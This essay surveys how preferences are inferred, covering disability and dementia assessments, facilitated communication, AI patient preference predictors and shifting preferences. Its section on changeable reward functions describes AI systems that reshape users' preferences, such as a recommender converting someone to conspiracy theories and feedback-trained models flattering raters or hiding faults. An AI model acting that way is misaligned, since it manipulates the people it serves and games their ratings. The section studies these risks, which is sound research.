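Sam may take the juice when it is in front of him but not be willing to work for it. To check, a therapist puts two chairs in a room. At first, Sam gets no reward for sitting in either. Then he gets juice for as long as he sits in one chair and music for as long as he sits in the other. If he spends most of the session in the juice chair, juice is the stronger reward. The therapist then withdraws both rewards and later restores them, to make sure that the rewards explain where he sits. In the 1992 study, choices between pairs separated people's preferences more clearly than the older method did, and better predicted which items would work as rewards in this kind of test.

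This is a stronger check than predicting more choices of the same sort, because it tests the inference against different behaviour. Thiessen used another version with five adults, who could press a switch to get food. They pressed it more when it delivered the foods they had chosen most often.

Carers can help by suggesting what to test. In 1996 Fisher and colleagues asked the carers of six children and teenagers to suggest items in as much detail as they liked. A carer might suggest smooth peanut butter on lightly toasted bread, or a particular game show watched in a particular baseball cap. The children then took the paired test twice, once with the standard items and once with the carers' suggestions. Their favourites from the carers' lists were stronger rewards than their favourites from the standard set. The carers also tried to rank the items by the child's preference, but were only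 slightly more accurate with their own suggestions than with the standard set. It is therefore sensible for carers to propose the options and for the person to choose.

### What the test leaves out

The paired test can compare only things that a therapist can present. Fisher and colleagues left out pony rides because they wanted rewards that staff could deliver immediately in a classroom or at home. Sam's choices do not show whether he would like to move house, have an operation or see his sister more often next year, because no object on the table represents those options. Choosing juice every time also does not show that he would want it at every meal, just as an empty bowl of potato chips does not show that a guest wants more.

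Some people also effectively choose from fewer options than they are offered. Thiessen describes a study by Davies and colleagues in which nine adults chose among six foods at once. Four of them did not favour the food they had liked best when foods were offered in pairs, but they tended to choose it more often as the number of foods fell. They may have had trouble comparing six foods at once. If so, an observer who assumed that they had considered all six would misinterpret their choices, much as a robot might misinterpret a gentle push from someone with a weak arm.

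Reaching is a poor measure of preference for people who can barely move. *Passive and Active Approach Responses in Preference Assessment for Children* (2008) describes three children with profound multiple disabilities who rarely reached for anything or pushed it away. When the researchers also counted looking, turning towards an activity and smiling, they could rank each child's preferences. These assessments still sometimes fail to find anything that works as a reward for people with such severe disabilities.

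### Politeness, pain and distress in dementia

Politeness can affect what older people with dementia choose in a preference assessment. Bigwood, Staples and Sharp (2026), in *Making Preference Assessments More Acceptable and Effective for People with Dementia*, worked with four people aged 80 to 96 who could still talk. One of them, Dorothy, chose a drawing pad and pens but had not used them by the next visit. She also kept offering the researchers tea. They suspected that she was choosing things to avoid offending them, so they began telling her that the items were already paid for and that nobody would mind if she disliked them. Participants in an earlier study had held back for fear of seeming greedy, and Erna left the last apple for the same reason.

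Another participant, Anna, largely ignored the items and talked to the researchers. They began giving her ten minutes of conversation before each session, so that her wish for company would not hide her interest in the items. When the researchers offered Nina an activity, she often said that she was lonely. Like Anna, she most obviously wanted company, which was not one of the choices.

Bigwood and her colleagues also counted smiles, frowns and puzzled looks. Before the sessions they asked carers how each person showed distress, since the signs vary. They planned to stop if they saw any of these signs, but never had to.

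Pain is more urgent to recognise. Nurses often use checklists that cover breathing, sounds, facial expression, body language and how easily the person can be comforted. There is good evidence that facial expressions help to identify pain. In 2007 Miriam Kunz and colleagues applied pressure to people with and without dementia and found that their facial reactions grew stronger as the pressure increased. People with dementia reacted more strongly, if anything, although many of them had difficulty rating their pain in words. Still, a grimace does not show what hurts, and fear or hunger can also raise a checklist score.

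One way to test whether distress comes from pain is to give painkillers and see whether the distress eases. Bettina Husebo and colleagues did this in a 2011 trial with 352 residents of Norwegian nursing homes who had dementia and disturbed behaviour. Residents in some units received painkillers on a fixed plan, which for most began with paracetamol. After eight weeks, their agitation scores were about 17% lower on average, an improvement that residents receiving usual care did not match. This suggests that some of the agitation was a sign of untreated pain. But some stronger painkillers are also sedating, so calmer behaviour alone does not prove that a particular resident was in pain.

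Researchers are trying to automate the detection of pain from facial expressions, but software trained on other people may work badly for those who need it most. Babak Taati and colleagues found in 2019 that standard programs located the eyes, mouth and other features less accurately on the faces of older people with dementia than on those of healthy older people. Errors in locating these features can make pain estimates less accurate.

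### When the helper writes the message

Facilitated communication shows how badly the interpretation of behaviour can go wrong. A helper supports the hand or arm of someone who cannot speak while they type or point to letters. The method spread quickly among families and teachers of autistic people in the early 1990s. People thought to have little language seemed to be writing fluent sentences and even poetry.

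In 1993 Douglas Wheeler and colleagues showed pictures to 12 autistic people and their helpers, and asked the autistic people to type what they saw. In some trials the autistic person and the helper saw different pictures, without the helper knowing. Nobody in those trials typed the name of the picture that only the autistic person had seen, and when they did name a picture, it was the one the helper had seen. Other controlled studies found the same, so the helpers had been writing the messages.

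Most helpers were sincere and did not know that they were guiding the disabled person's hand. Some of the messages accused parents of abuse, and courts and social workers separated families before anyone checked who had written them. The method also replaced whatever the disabled people might have expressed with the helpers' words.

Giving the helper and the disabled person different information showed which of them had written the messages. The fluency of the messages was not evidence of this, and neither was the families' conviction that they recognised the writer. Thiessen's switch and Sam's chairs pass this kind of test more easily because the person acts alone. The same question of authorship arises when a language model writes on behalf of an unconscious patient.

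### Deciding as the patient would have decided

When adults lose the capacity to make medical decisions, doctors usually turn to a relative or another surrogate. The usual standard is substituted judgement, under which the surrogate tries to decide as the patient would have if she still had capacity. It matters most when medicine alone cannot settle the choice. Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2026), in *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction*, give the example of a treatment that offers a longer life of lower quality. (Whether a healthy person's wishes should still bind her after dementia has changed her is a separate question.)

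Relatives are not very good at predicting which treatments a patient would want. To test this, researchers usually ask a competent person what they would want in various hypothetical situations, and separately ask a relative to predict the answers. David Shalowitz and colleagues reviewed 16 such studies in 2006 and found that surrogate decision-makers were right 68% of the time. They did no better when the patient had chosen them for the role or had discussed treatment with them beforehand. Other research suggests that relatives partly assume the patient wants what they would want themselves.

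Whether 68% accuracy is good depends on how varied patients' wishes are. If 70 patients in 100 want a treatment, a surrogate who always says "yes" will be right 70% of the time without knowing anything about the patient. Patients are also answering questions about situations most of them have never experienced, and some would answer differently if asked again. Their answers are still the best available, and relatives often get them wrong. Many relatives also find the responsibility very stressful, and some patients have nobody who can answer for them.

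### Predicting from similar people

Annette Rid and David Wendler proposed supplementing relatives' judgement with a patient preference predictor. Researchers would survey a large population about the treatments they would want if they lost capacity, and record their age, sex and other characteristics. When a patient could no longer decide, the predictor would estimate her wishes from the answers of similar people. According to Earp and colleagues, there is evidence that predictions based on basic demographic facts could be about as accurate as those made by relatives.

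Starke, Jox and colleagues built the first version to use machine learning. The Institute of the History and Ethics in Medicine's *Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction* (2025) reports that they used data from 1,811 Swiss people in a European survey of health and ageing. They trained three models to predict whether each person would want resuscitation if their heart and breathing stopped. One used only demographic facts, another used information likely to be in medical records, and a third added more about the person's preferences. The researchers split the data into five parts, trained each model on four and tested it on the fifth, then repeated this until every part had served as the test.

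All three models predicted people's answers better than their partners did, with accuracy of up to 70.6%. However, if two-thirds of the population wanted resuscitation, guessing "yes" for everyone would be almost as accurate. The study also covers only one yes-or-no decision in one country, and its participants were survey respondents who could answer for themselves. It shows that a statistical model can predict a person's answer at least as well as a partner can. Partners don't predict very accurately, but they are the relevant comparison for a patient whose partner would otherwise have to guess.

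The main objection to such predictors is that they use the wrong sort of evidence. In *Personalized Patient Preference Predictors are Neither Technically Feasible nor Ethically Desirable*, Sharadin compares them to sentencing an offender partly on the reoffending rate of his race. He argues that a decision about resuscitating a woman should rest on whatever disposes her to want it or not, rather than on what others like her tend to want. The comparison is a little harsh, since a sentence is imposed on the offender for the sake of others, while the predictor is meant to give the patient what she wants. Still, a woman who has long disagreed with her neighbours might reasonably object to having their opinions determine her care.

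### Predicting from the patient's own records

*A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare* (Earp et al., 2024) answers this objection by proposing to fine-tune a language model, or train it further, on material specific to the patient. This could include emails, blog posts, medical records, earlier treatment decisions and answers to questionnaires. A doctor would then describe the patient's condition and ask the model what the patient would choose.

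Sharadin doubts that language models can predict patients' medical choices. The models learn to predict the next word, and he sees no reason to expect that training to carry over to medical choices. Weather models also make predictions, but not about whether a patient would want resuscitation. He adds that small changes in a question's wording can change a language model's answer, and that fine-tuning can change which wordings work.

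Earp and colleagues reply that only experiments can settle this, and that people are sensitive to wording too. They point to Park and colleagues' simulations and suggest that "something like 85% accuracy" would be much better than most human surrogates achieve. That comparison is misleading because the 85% is relative to how consistently people give the same answers themselves, while the 68% for relatives is the share of predictions that were correct. On the measure used for relatives, the interview-based simulations scored about 69%, mostly on social and political attitudes. The simulations also used the interviews directly, without fine-tuning. Marchegiani (2026), in *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary*, thinks a fine-tuned model would almost certainly do worse.

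The records may also be unreliable, because people present themselves selectively on social media and a remark about a stranger's illness may have been a joke. Earp and colleagues accept this, and would prefer people to choose in advance which records a predictor may use. They also point out that people try to make a good impression when they plan their care with a doctor, for example by sounding more religious or devoted to their families than they are.

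Even sincere statements may be poor predictions of what someone will want once ill. In *Ethical Complexities in Utilizing Artificial Intelligence for Surrogate Decision Making*, Blumenthal-Barby, Fletcher and colleagues (2024) imagine someone whose posts consistently say that she would rather die than live with a spinal cord injury. Many people with such injuries find life better than they expected, so a predictor that captured her posts perfectly would repeat her mistake. Earp and colleagues correctly reply that written directives and relatives' memories share this weakness. Still, a more accurate predictor of what healthy people say would not necessarily be a better guide to what they would want once ill.

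### Quoting the patient instead

Marchegiani argues that the personalised predictor fails whatever the records contain. She imagines Alice, who is unconscious after a car crash. Life support might save her, but she would be completely paralysed. Suppose that a month earlier, in a long and thoughtful exchange of messages, Alice had told a close friend that she could imagine nothing worse. A predictor might correctly predict that she would refuse life support, but it would be unnecessary, because her family could read the messages themselves and see when she wrote them, to whom and how seriously. If Alice never wrote anything relevant, the predictor will still produce an answer, based on patterns in other people's writing. That answer is unhelpful, and it is also misleading because it seems to come from her.

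The hardest case is a person who has expressed conflicting views. For most of her life, Alice belonged to a church that condemns withdrawing life support, and she often said she agreed. Recently she told a friend that she had doubts, but she kept repeating the old view to her family because she feared their judgement. A fine-tuned model would tend to reproduce the view she had expressed most often. Giving more weight to recent messages, as Earp and colleagues suggest doing for important sources, would not help here, because she was expressing both views at the same time and in equally private conversations.

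Marchegiani's alternative is a search tool, the patient preference retriever. It would search Alice's records for statements relevant to the decision. It would show them word for word, with dates, sources and links, sorted into those for and against treatment. If it found nothing, it would not have to make up an answer. Her family and doctors would weigh the statements themselves.

This would avoid the central fault of facilitated communication, because nobody else's words would be presented as Alice's. A predictor that wrote in her style would be especially prone to that fault, because her family might take familiar phrasing as a sign that the opinion was hers. Designers could adapt Wheeler and colleagues' test for it by giving the model another patient's records, or none, and checking whether its answer changed.

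But Marchegiani's dilemma leaves out cases where the evidence is weak and scattered, as it was in Park and colleagues' interviews, where far more answers were implied than stated. A model might combine many small clues better than a tired family could. Marchegiani would probably reply that the model could do so only by relying on what such clues mean in other people. That is right, but her own tool cannot avoid this either. In her illustration, it lists "My faith is a big part of who I am" as a reason to continue treatment, and registering as an organ donor as a reason to stop. Neither mentions life support, so sorting them this way depends on assumptions about what believers and donors usually want.

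The retriever would also expose more private information. A search for Alice's views on paralysis might reveal an affair or a friend's secrets to her family. Marchegiani accepts that exact quotations make this problem worse than a prediction would, and suggests that someone bound by confidentiality could read the results first. The retriever may also give a family six quotations on each side of the decision. She regards this as an advantage, since a confident answer would hide real uncertainty, but someone still has to decide, and there may be little time.

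### Does a correct prediction respect the patient?

The philosopher Annoni, whose argument Marchegiani describes, thinks that even a predictor that was always right would not preserve the patient's autonomy. He argues that autonomy involves taking part in the decision, and that the preferences that count are those a patient has expressed in an act of self-determination, such as signing an advance directive. Earp and colleagues reply that a predictor based on a patient's own words stays connected to the values she really had. Annoni seems right that predicting a decision is different from letting someone make it. But his standard also excludes a relative's guess, so it gives no reason to prefer the relative when there is no directive.

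Researchers also disagree about what a predictor should predict. A patient who is terrified of needles might have refused an injection she needed, even though she badly wanted to live. Earp and colleagues would want the predictor to favour the injection, because they think it should follow her deeper values and not choices driven by irrational fear or weakness of will. This is sensible, but it brings back Armstrong and Mindermann's problem, since her record alone cannot establish that the refusal was the mistake. It also undermines the usual test of accuracy, because researchers who score a predictor by whether it matches what people say they would choose will mark it wrong whenever it correctly overrides a fear.

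A prediction could put pressure on families. Blumenthal-Barby and colleagues describe a woman in intensive care whose children doubt that dialysis would help her. The predictor recommends dialysis based on her old posts, although her children have watched her decline since then and know that she liked to appear happy to her friends. They could overrule the predictor, but courts generally give substituted judgement priority over a patient's best interests, and doctors might feel bound by a prediction that looks like the most precise form of substituted judgement.

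Earp and colleagues would make the predictor optional and keep people responsible for the decision. They think a prediction that differs from the relatives' choice might help them notice that they are following their own wishes rather than the patient's, and that sharing the burden might comfort them. A reviewer of their paper thought families might still feel obliged to use an optional tool, particularly if staff became upset when they went against its prediction. Earp and colleagues acknowledge this risk and propose small, closely supervised trials. Nobody yet knows whether a prediction would do more to comfort relatives or to make them feel criticised.

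### What exists so far

Earp and colleagues have not finished and formally tested their proposed system, and Marchegiani's retriever is also only a proposal, but researchers have tested similar but simpler predictors. Cheng, in *Can Large Language Models Predict Patient Treatment Choices?*, reports that GPT-4, an early model by current standards, predicted choices between treatments about 70% of the time from examples of earlier choices. In one experiment, its accuracy rose from 53% with five examples to 64% with ten, then levelled off. *Using Artificial Intelligence to Predict Patient's Preferences*, an apparently related report by Reed and Ozdemir, used 50 artificial patients based on real choices about cancer care. Each answered 48 questions about trading survival against health and cost. Cheng, Gonzalez and colleagues, in *Can AI Learn Patient Preferences?*, describe the earlier results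 as predictions of average choices and say it remained unclear whether such models could capture differences between individuals, as a personalised predictor would need to do.

A team in Singapore is developing an assistant that learns a person's priorities by presenting a series of medical situations, then suggests treatments and shows which values led to each suggestion. NUS Medicine's *P4 (Personalised Patient Preference Predictor)* reports 86.7% agreement between participants and an early prototype. This is encouraging, but it is comparable with the 68% for relatives only if participants gave their own answers before seeing the assistant's, because Johansson and colleagues' work on choice blindness suggests that people can sincerely endorse an answer that was not their own.

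Testing a predictor on real patients is harder still. *Should an AI copy of you help decide if you live* describes a project, still in its conceptual phase, using records from Harborview, an American hospital. Its researcher, Ahmad, can confirm a prediction only if the patient survives and recovers enough to say whether it was right. This test would leave out everyone who died, including any patient who would have wanted a treatment the model predicted she would refuse. Survivors may also have changed their minds because of what happened to them.

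Sharadin would prefer that many more people write advance directives, and suggests requiring one for publicly subsidised non-emergency care. Earp and colleagues answer that decades of encouragement have had limited success, and cite a review that found no evidence that planning ahead makes people's care more likely to match their goals. They welcome a compromise by Ballantyne and Style, in which a predictor drafts a directive while the person can still read and correct it. The person's approval would be their own act, which should satisfy Annoni, and their corrections would show how often the predictor was wrong.

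Sharadin also worries that the draft might influence her. Rewarding a system only for accurate predictions does not favour reporting people's wishes over making them easier to predict. This is a risk for someone reading a persuasive draft of her own values, though not for an unconscious patient. *Words to Describe What I'm Feeling* (Sim, Quek and colleagues, 2025), a study of AI agents for this kind of planning, concludes that designers must moderate users' expectations and settle who oversees when an agent starts and stops acting. Sam has never been able to read or approve anything, so all of these systems would have little information to use, and the best evidence of his preferences is still which chair he sits in.

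## Which preferences should a machine serve when they change?

A machine that correctly works out what someone wants in January may be wrong by June. The person may have reconsidered, grown older or got used to something. They may also have answered carelessly in January, or the machine may have changed what they want.

### Changed minds and tired answers

Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, measured how much people's moral choices change over a few days. They described pairs of imaginary patients and asked which patient in each pair should get the only available kidney. The patients differed in up to eight ways, including how many years of life the transplant would add, how long they had waited, how many children depended on them and whether they had committed violent crimes. Each session had 60 pairs, and the sessions were about two days apart. Six of the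 pairs appeared twice in every session, with the details rearranged so that people were less likely to remember them. The results cover 404 people who completed three to five sessions.

On average, people changed their answer to a repeated pair 6 to 20% of the time, depending on the pair. They did so least often when seven of the eight facts favoured the same patient. People who considered more facts changed their answers more often. People who took longer to decide also changed their answers more often, though the effect was smaller. Carelessness alone would not explain this pattern.

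Some people also seemed to change how they decided. The researchers fitted a separate model to each person's choices in each session, and the further apart two sessions were, the less the models matched, though the trend was weak. Models trained on people's choices had error rates 5 to 16 percentage points higher for the least stable group than for the most stable, depending on the type of model. In three tests out of four, predictions for the least stable group also got worse as the training data aged.

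People who gave steadier answers came to base their choices more on whichever fact mattered most to them. For example, a woman might at first give a year on the waiting list as much weight as an extra year of life, but by the last session give it only a fifth as much.

| | Extra years of life | Years waiting | Score in first session | Score in last session |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patient A | 15 | 2 | 17 | 15.4 |
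| Patient B | 10 | 8 | 18 | 11.6 |

A participant gives the kidney to patient B in the first session and to patient A in the last. She may have decided on reflection that waiting time should not matter much, or she may have grown tired of comparing so many facts. A hospital that wanted its allocation system to reflect her views should use her last answers if she changed her mind on reflection, and her first answers if she was tired. Her choices are the same either way, so the hospital cannot tell from them which answers to use. Keswani and colleagues conclude that even a long record of choices does not contain enough information to explain why someone changed.

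Testing her again after a few weeks' rest might help. If waiting time mattered to her again, tiredness would be the better explanation, though someone would still have to decide that her rested judgement counts for more. The researchers could also ask her, but when they asked people who finished all five sessions how much each fact had influenced them, their reports did not fully match the influence inferred from their choices. The gap was, if anything, larger among people with steadier answers, who relied on few facts but reported that more had mattered. That difference was of borderline significance and disappeared when people ranked the facts instead of scoring them. The gap does not show whether the people or the fitted models were wrong.

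These were hypothetical choices by laypeople over a couple of weeks. Preferences probably change more over a lifetime. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) reviews evidence that novelty and social approval matter especially to adolescents, and that older people increasingly value close relationships. Choosing something can also make people like it more, particularly if they had no strong preference beforehand. A service that persuades someone to try a film may therefore help create the taste it later infers from her viewing.

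### When the machine can change the person

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) extends the Markov decision process so that a person can be in different cognitive states, each with its own reward function, and the machine's actions can move her from one state to another. A cognitive state includes her preferences, beliefs, mood and anything else that affects how she rates things. Each reward function assigns a value to every situation, including those in which she would be in a different state, so when sober she can object to what she would ask for when drunk.

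Their main example is Bob, who dislikes conspiracy theories. A recommender system can leave him alone or show him some, and a single exposure turns him into a believer. Before that, he rates being left alone at 10 and being shown a conspiracy theory at −100. Afterwards, he rates each further one at 100. Suppose the system adds up Bob's ratings, using the preferences he holds at each step.

| Steps | Total if the system leaves him alone | Total if it always shows him conspiracy theories |
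|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | −100 |
| 2 | 20 | 0 |
| 3 | 30 | 100 |
| 10 | 100 | 800 |

If the system plans more than two steps ahead, it will convert Bob to conspiracy theories, even if nobody programs it to spread them or to put profit ahead of his satisfaction. Carroll and colleagues argue that recommender systems trained to maximise engagement over time have much the same aim, because each click reflects what the user wants at that moment.

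They call this an incentive for influence. It exists whenever every best plan changes how the person's preferences develop compared with doing nothing, even if the change is only a side effect. They also prove a more general result for cases with two possible reward functions and a change that cannot be undone. If the person's average satisfaction could be higher after the change than it could ever be without it, a machine that plans far enough ahead will bring the change about.

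Planning less far ahead would protect Bob, but it can cause other problems. A system that plans only one step ahead will choose clickbait because it gets a click today, while one that plans further ahead may avoid it because clickbait reduces the user's trust later.

A critic might reply that −100 is too small, and that if Bob really dreaded becoming a believer, he should give a figure large enough to outweigh years of later enjoyment. But the converted Bob could then raise his ratings too, and there would be no obvious place to stop. Adding ratings from before and after the conversion also assumes that both are on the same scale, which philosophers and economists dispute.

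Bob is hypothetical, but evidence suggests that language models can change real people's beliefs. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) cites an experiment by Costello and colleagues in which short conversations with an AI reduced people's belief in conspiracy theories by 20% on average, for at least two months. Jakesch and colleagues found that writing with the help of an opinionated language model shifted people's views on policy. In a study by Salvi and colleagues, GPT-4 was more persuasive than humans 64% of the time when it had the person's basic demographic information.

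Ordinary use of a service can also affect people. Kanwal and Tran describe an experiment before the 2018 American elections in which people who gave up Facebook became less politically polarised and reported greater well-being. These studies mostly measured opinions and moods rather than wants, and none tested whether a system would learn to make its users easier to please. They do suggest that a system with an incentive to do this would be able to.

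### Serving the original preferences

A system that judged everything by the preferences a person had at the start would leave Bob alone. But if he had already believed in conspiracy theories when it learned his preferences, it would keep showing them to him, and if he began to have doubts, it would try to restore his belief. Carroll and colleagues call this "reward lock-in". Similarly, a therapy chatbot that served a man's initial wishes might encourage unhealthy patterns of thought that he would otherwise have come to question. Relearning his preferences every few months would not necessarily help, because by then he might sincerely ask for more of the same.

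Serving someone's original preferences can also turn him into a person who hates the result. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man called Derek wants above all to be a poet, even if it would not make him happy. He does nothing about it, but his AI assistant could motivate him. If he became a poet, he would dislike the life, rating it −10 at every step. An assistant that served his original ambition would make him a poet and keep him one indefinitely.

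The assistant would not have misunderstood Derek, who never thought happiness was the point. Carroll and colleagues think it should leave him alone, but accept that readers may disagree. Someone who cares more about achievement than contentment might well think an unhappy poet has the better life.

Tomašev and colleagues at Google DeepMind study lock-in across a population in which everyone has an assistant. In their model, each assistant gradually updates its estimate of its user's values. The user relies on the assistant, so his values drift towards that estimate. They also drift towards his friends' values and the values that would best suit his circumstances.

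Suppose that a man is approaching retirement, and the balance between work and family that would suit him best shifts by one point a month. Let v be the speed of that shift, w the share of the remaining gap that he closes for himself each month, α the strength of the assistant's pull and λ the speed at which it updates its estimate. If we ignore his friends and chance, the model's equations imply that he will end up behind by

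gap = v(1 + α/λ)/w

With v at 1 and w at 0.1, the results are as follows.

| Assistant | α | λ | Points behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | – | 10 |
| Updates slowly | 0.2 | 0.1 | 30 |
| Updates quickly | 0.2 | 0.5 | 14 |

If the assistant never updated its estimate, the gap would keep growing. He might not notice, because in this model people go on using an assistant as long as it agrees with them, even when both are out of date.

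Tomašev and colleagues conclude that assistants should adapt as people's values change. In their model, they assume, but do not show, that assistants pull people towards their old values. They also assume that people do better when their values fit their surroundings, although they acknowledge that resisting those surroundings is sometimes a moral duty. Quick updating would not have helped Bob, because an assistant could convert him and then stay up to date by adopting his new views.

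### Eight possible objectives

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives that a designer could give a machine. The table shows what the machine would do under each objective over several steps with Bob, who starts out disliking conspiracy theories, and with Derek.

| Objective | Preferences that count | Bob | Derek |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time | Those he has at each moment | Convert him | Leave him alone |
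| Final | Those he ends up with | Convert him | Encourage him until the last step |
| Initial | Those he starts with | Leave him alone | Encourage him |
| Natural shifts | Those he would have had at each moment without the machine | Leave him alone | Encourage him |
| Constrained real-time | Those he has at each moment, but the machine must not affect how they develop | Leave him alone | Leave him alone |
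| Myopic | Those he has now, looking one step ahead | Leave him alone | Encourage him |
| Privileged | One set that the designer considers correct | Depends on the set | Depends on the set |
| ParetoUD | Every set he could come to have | Leave him alone | Leave him alone |

The final objective permits even more influence than the real-time one. It ignores Bob's original horror, so converting him produces a net gain after a single step. Carroll and colleagues think that the usual way of training language models on human feedback resembles this objective, because people rate an answer after reading it. A model can therefore get higher ratings by flattering them or hiding its faults.

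The natural-shifts objective avoids some lock-in because it follows the changes that would have happened anyway. But Derek would have stayed ambitious if left to himself, so the machine still makes him a poet. The objective also doesn't reward the machine for helping people develop in better ways than they would have alone. A myopic machine will serve clickbait, and it cannot carry out plans whose benefits take time to appear.

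The privileged objective works well if the designer picks the right preferences, but which preferences are right is the original question. Carroll and colleagues put Yudkowsky's coherent extrapolated volition in this category, along with attempts to correct people's biases.

The constrained real-time objective and ParetoUD avoid both bad outcomes, often by having the machine do nothing. Under ParetoUD, the machine may act only if the result scores at least as high as inaction under every reward function the person could come to have. Among the plans that pass, it chooses one that cannot be improved under one reward function without scoring lower under another. This allows some influence. For example, a tutor could teach algebra to a pupil who wants the lessons beforehand and is glad of them afterwards. But a plan is blocked if it scores below inaction under even one of these reward functions,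 and for people who change a great deal, it usually will.

None of the eight formulas gives a good answer in every case, and Carroll and colleagues offer a reason to doubt that any formula could. Diana, tired and scrolling through her phone on the sofa, does not want her AI personal trainer to nudge her to exercise. After exercising, she feels energetic and wants the nudges, even at future times when she will be tired and object to them. If Diana's ratings are the same as Bob's, with −100 for the first nudge and 100 for each later one, the two cases are mathematically identical. A rule based only on the ratings therefore cannot get Diana to exercise without also converting Bob.

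Many people would want the trainer to nudge Diana but would object to converting Bob. The ratings probably leave out whatever makes the two cases different. A designer would need to know what to add, and Carroll and colleagues doubt that anyone could list it all for a system as open-ended as a social media feed.

### Which changes are legitimate?

The missing information might be about how the preferences changed. Roughly, a change is legitimate if a helper should respect the new preferences as the person's own. Researchers have proposed several ways to recognise legitimate changes.

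The most obvious test is whether the person consented to the change beforehand. Bob never agreed to become a believer, but Diana did not agree to the nudge either, and she may be better off for it. Consent can also become outdated. Carroll and colleagues describe a woman with health problems who tells her assistant to refuse all her future requests for unhealthy food, and later asks it to order a burger. If she is only tempted, refusing is what she asked for. If she has recovered, or has reconsidered how she wants to live, her earlier instruction holds her to a preference she no longer has.

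Later endorsement would allow the trainer to nudge Diana, since she is glad afterwards. Parents often justify piano practice the same way. But if Diana's assistant learns that soothing her worries about her health is easier than keeping her to her diet, she ends up eating badly without guilt and is sincerely satisfied. The converted Bob is satisfied too. In both cases, the influence that changed the person also produced the endorsement.

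Requiring both consent and endorsement would rule out Diana's nudge, but not every bad case. A man who willingly goes on a cult's weekend retreat and comes home a grateful member would meet both requirements.

Another approach compares the person's preferences with how they would have developed without the machine, and treats large differences as suspect. It correctly flags Bob's conversion and the soothing assistant. But it would also flag a program that helped a gambler to stop when his habit would otherwise have got worse, and the conversations that weakened people's belief in conspiracy theories. The baseline is also hard to define for some systems, since a news feed has to put something first. In the clickbait example, Carroll and colleagues use a feed ranked by users' votes as the default, and acknowledge that this is somewhat arbitrary.

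Finally, a change might be legitimate if it comes from accurate information. This seems right for someone who stops taking a medicine after learning that it does not work. However, a feed of short, exciting videos could weaken a person's taste for long books without telling her anything false.

### Limiting the machine's influence

Kanwal and Tran combine versions of these ideas. Their machine pursues its best estimate of a person's well-being, subject to five constraints. It must not create too much conflict among her immediate wants, practical goals, longer-term commitments and values. She must not regret too much of what happened when the period ends. The machine may shift her preferences only within limits. It must not make her more mistaken about facts that affect what she wants. It should keep more of her options open when its estimate of her preferences is less certain.

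To measure the machine's influence, they compare a person's expected preferences with those she would have had under some baseline. Suppose a woman's interest in long books would stay at 60 out of 100 without a video app, but falls to 58, 56 and 54 over three months with it. The gaps of 2, 4 and 6 add up to 12. If the limit on the total were 10, the app would have to behave differently. A second limit applies to the gap at any one time. The baseline can be something other than inaction, and for a tutoring system it might be what a human tutor would do.

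Using several constraints together catches some cases that a single test would miss, but the soothing assistant passes nearly all of them. The woman endorses the result, and she has less inner conflict because she no longer worries about her diet. If the assistant never misled her, it has not made her more mistaken either. Only the limit on influence clearly rules it out, and that limit could also stop a program from helping the gambler. Kanwal and Tran accept that a baseline of no intervention is inadequate when someone's existing preferences reflect addiction or discrimination.

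They also leave open how to measure preferences, which baseline to use and how large the limits should be. Designers could not yet build a system from this proposal, but it identifies decisions that they would otherwise make without noticing. Kanwal and Tran sensibly suggest that requirements should become stricter as a system's influence grows. For example, an app that plans bus journeys needs fewer safeguards than a chatbot that someone confides in every night.

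Carroll and colleagues are cautiously optimistic, because people often manage to help friends who change their minds without a theory of how to do it. Diana could probably manage without one too, for example by deciding each Sunday how often her trainer may nudge her that week and keeping the right to switch it off. This would limit the harm if the trainer followed the wrong preference, though it would not settle whether the tired Diana or the energetic one is right.

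## What does personal identity have to do with whose preferences count?

A student and the pensioner she becomes may have much less in common than Diana on the sofa and Diana an hour later, after exercising. Some philosophers think this affects how much the wishes of the student should count in decisions about the pensioner, and vice versa. Their argument grew out of the older problem of what makes someone the same person over time.

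### Memory, minds and organisms

When a friend finds religion, people may say he is "a different person now". They mean that he has changed a great deal, not that he has stopped existing and someone else has taken his place. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Identity* separates these two ideas. Philosophers who ask about identity over time are concerned with the second, because they want to know what it takes for someone to continue existing.

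In the 1690s John Locke defined a person as a thinking being that can consider itself as "the same thinking thing, in different times and places". Philosophers often credit him with the view that a past person is you if you can remember that person's experiences. The encyclopedia illustrates the standard objection with a student who pays a library fine. As a lawyer in middle age she remembers paying it. In old age she remembers her legal career but nothing of her youth. If memory determines identity, the student is the lawyer and the lawyer is the old woman, yet the old woman is not the student, which is impossible.

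Later philosophers answered this by allowing indirect links. The old woman is the student because she remembers being the lawyer, who remembered being the student. They also looked beyond memory, since nobody can remember dreamless sleep and it would be absurd to conclude that the sleeper was a different person. Most of a sleeper's beliefs last through the night and help cause what she believes in the morning.

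These links come in two forms. Psychological connectedness is the degree to which a person at two times shares memories, intentions, beliefs and character. Psychological continuity is an overlapping chain of such connections. The old woman is only weakly connected to the student but fully continuous with her. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Identity and Ethics* defines the modern psychological view as the claim that people at two different times are the same person if and only if one is uniquely continuous with the other.

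The main rival to the psychological view is animalism, which holds that we are living organisms and last as long as the organism does. Animalism fits the ordinary belief that each of us was once a foetus, which is hard to square with the psychological view because no adult has any psychological link to a 12-week-old foetus. Animalists also argue that the psychological view implies too many thinkers. The human animal where you are sitting has your brain, so it presumably thinks, and if you are something other than that animal, there are two thinkers there. The usual objection to animalism is that if surgeons moved your brain into another body, you would be the brainless body left behind, and someone else would wake up with your memories and plans.

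### Parfit's division

In *Personal Identity*, Parfit (1971) argued that identity matters less than people assume. He imagined surgeons dividing his brain and putting each half into a new body, so that two people wake up with his character and apparent memories. People have survived with half their brain destroyed, so he would presumably survive if only one half were transplanted successfully. If both transplants work, he asked, "How could a double success be a failure?" But one person cannot be two people, and nothing makes him one of them rather than the other.

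Some philosophers reply that two people had shared his body all along and the surgeons only separated them. A more common reply is that he ceases to exist, because survival requires that nobody else be continuous with him. On that view, he could save his life by paying a nurse to destroy one of the halves. Parfit thought it absurd to fear division as one fears death. He compared someone who did so to a man who hears of a drug that would double his years of life and regards taking it as dying.

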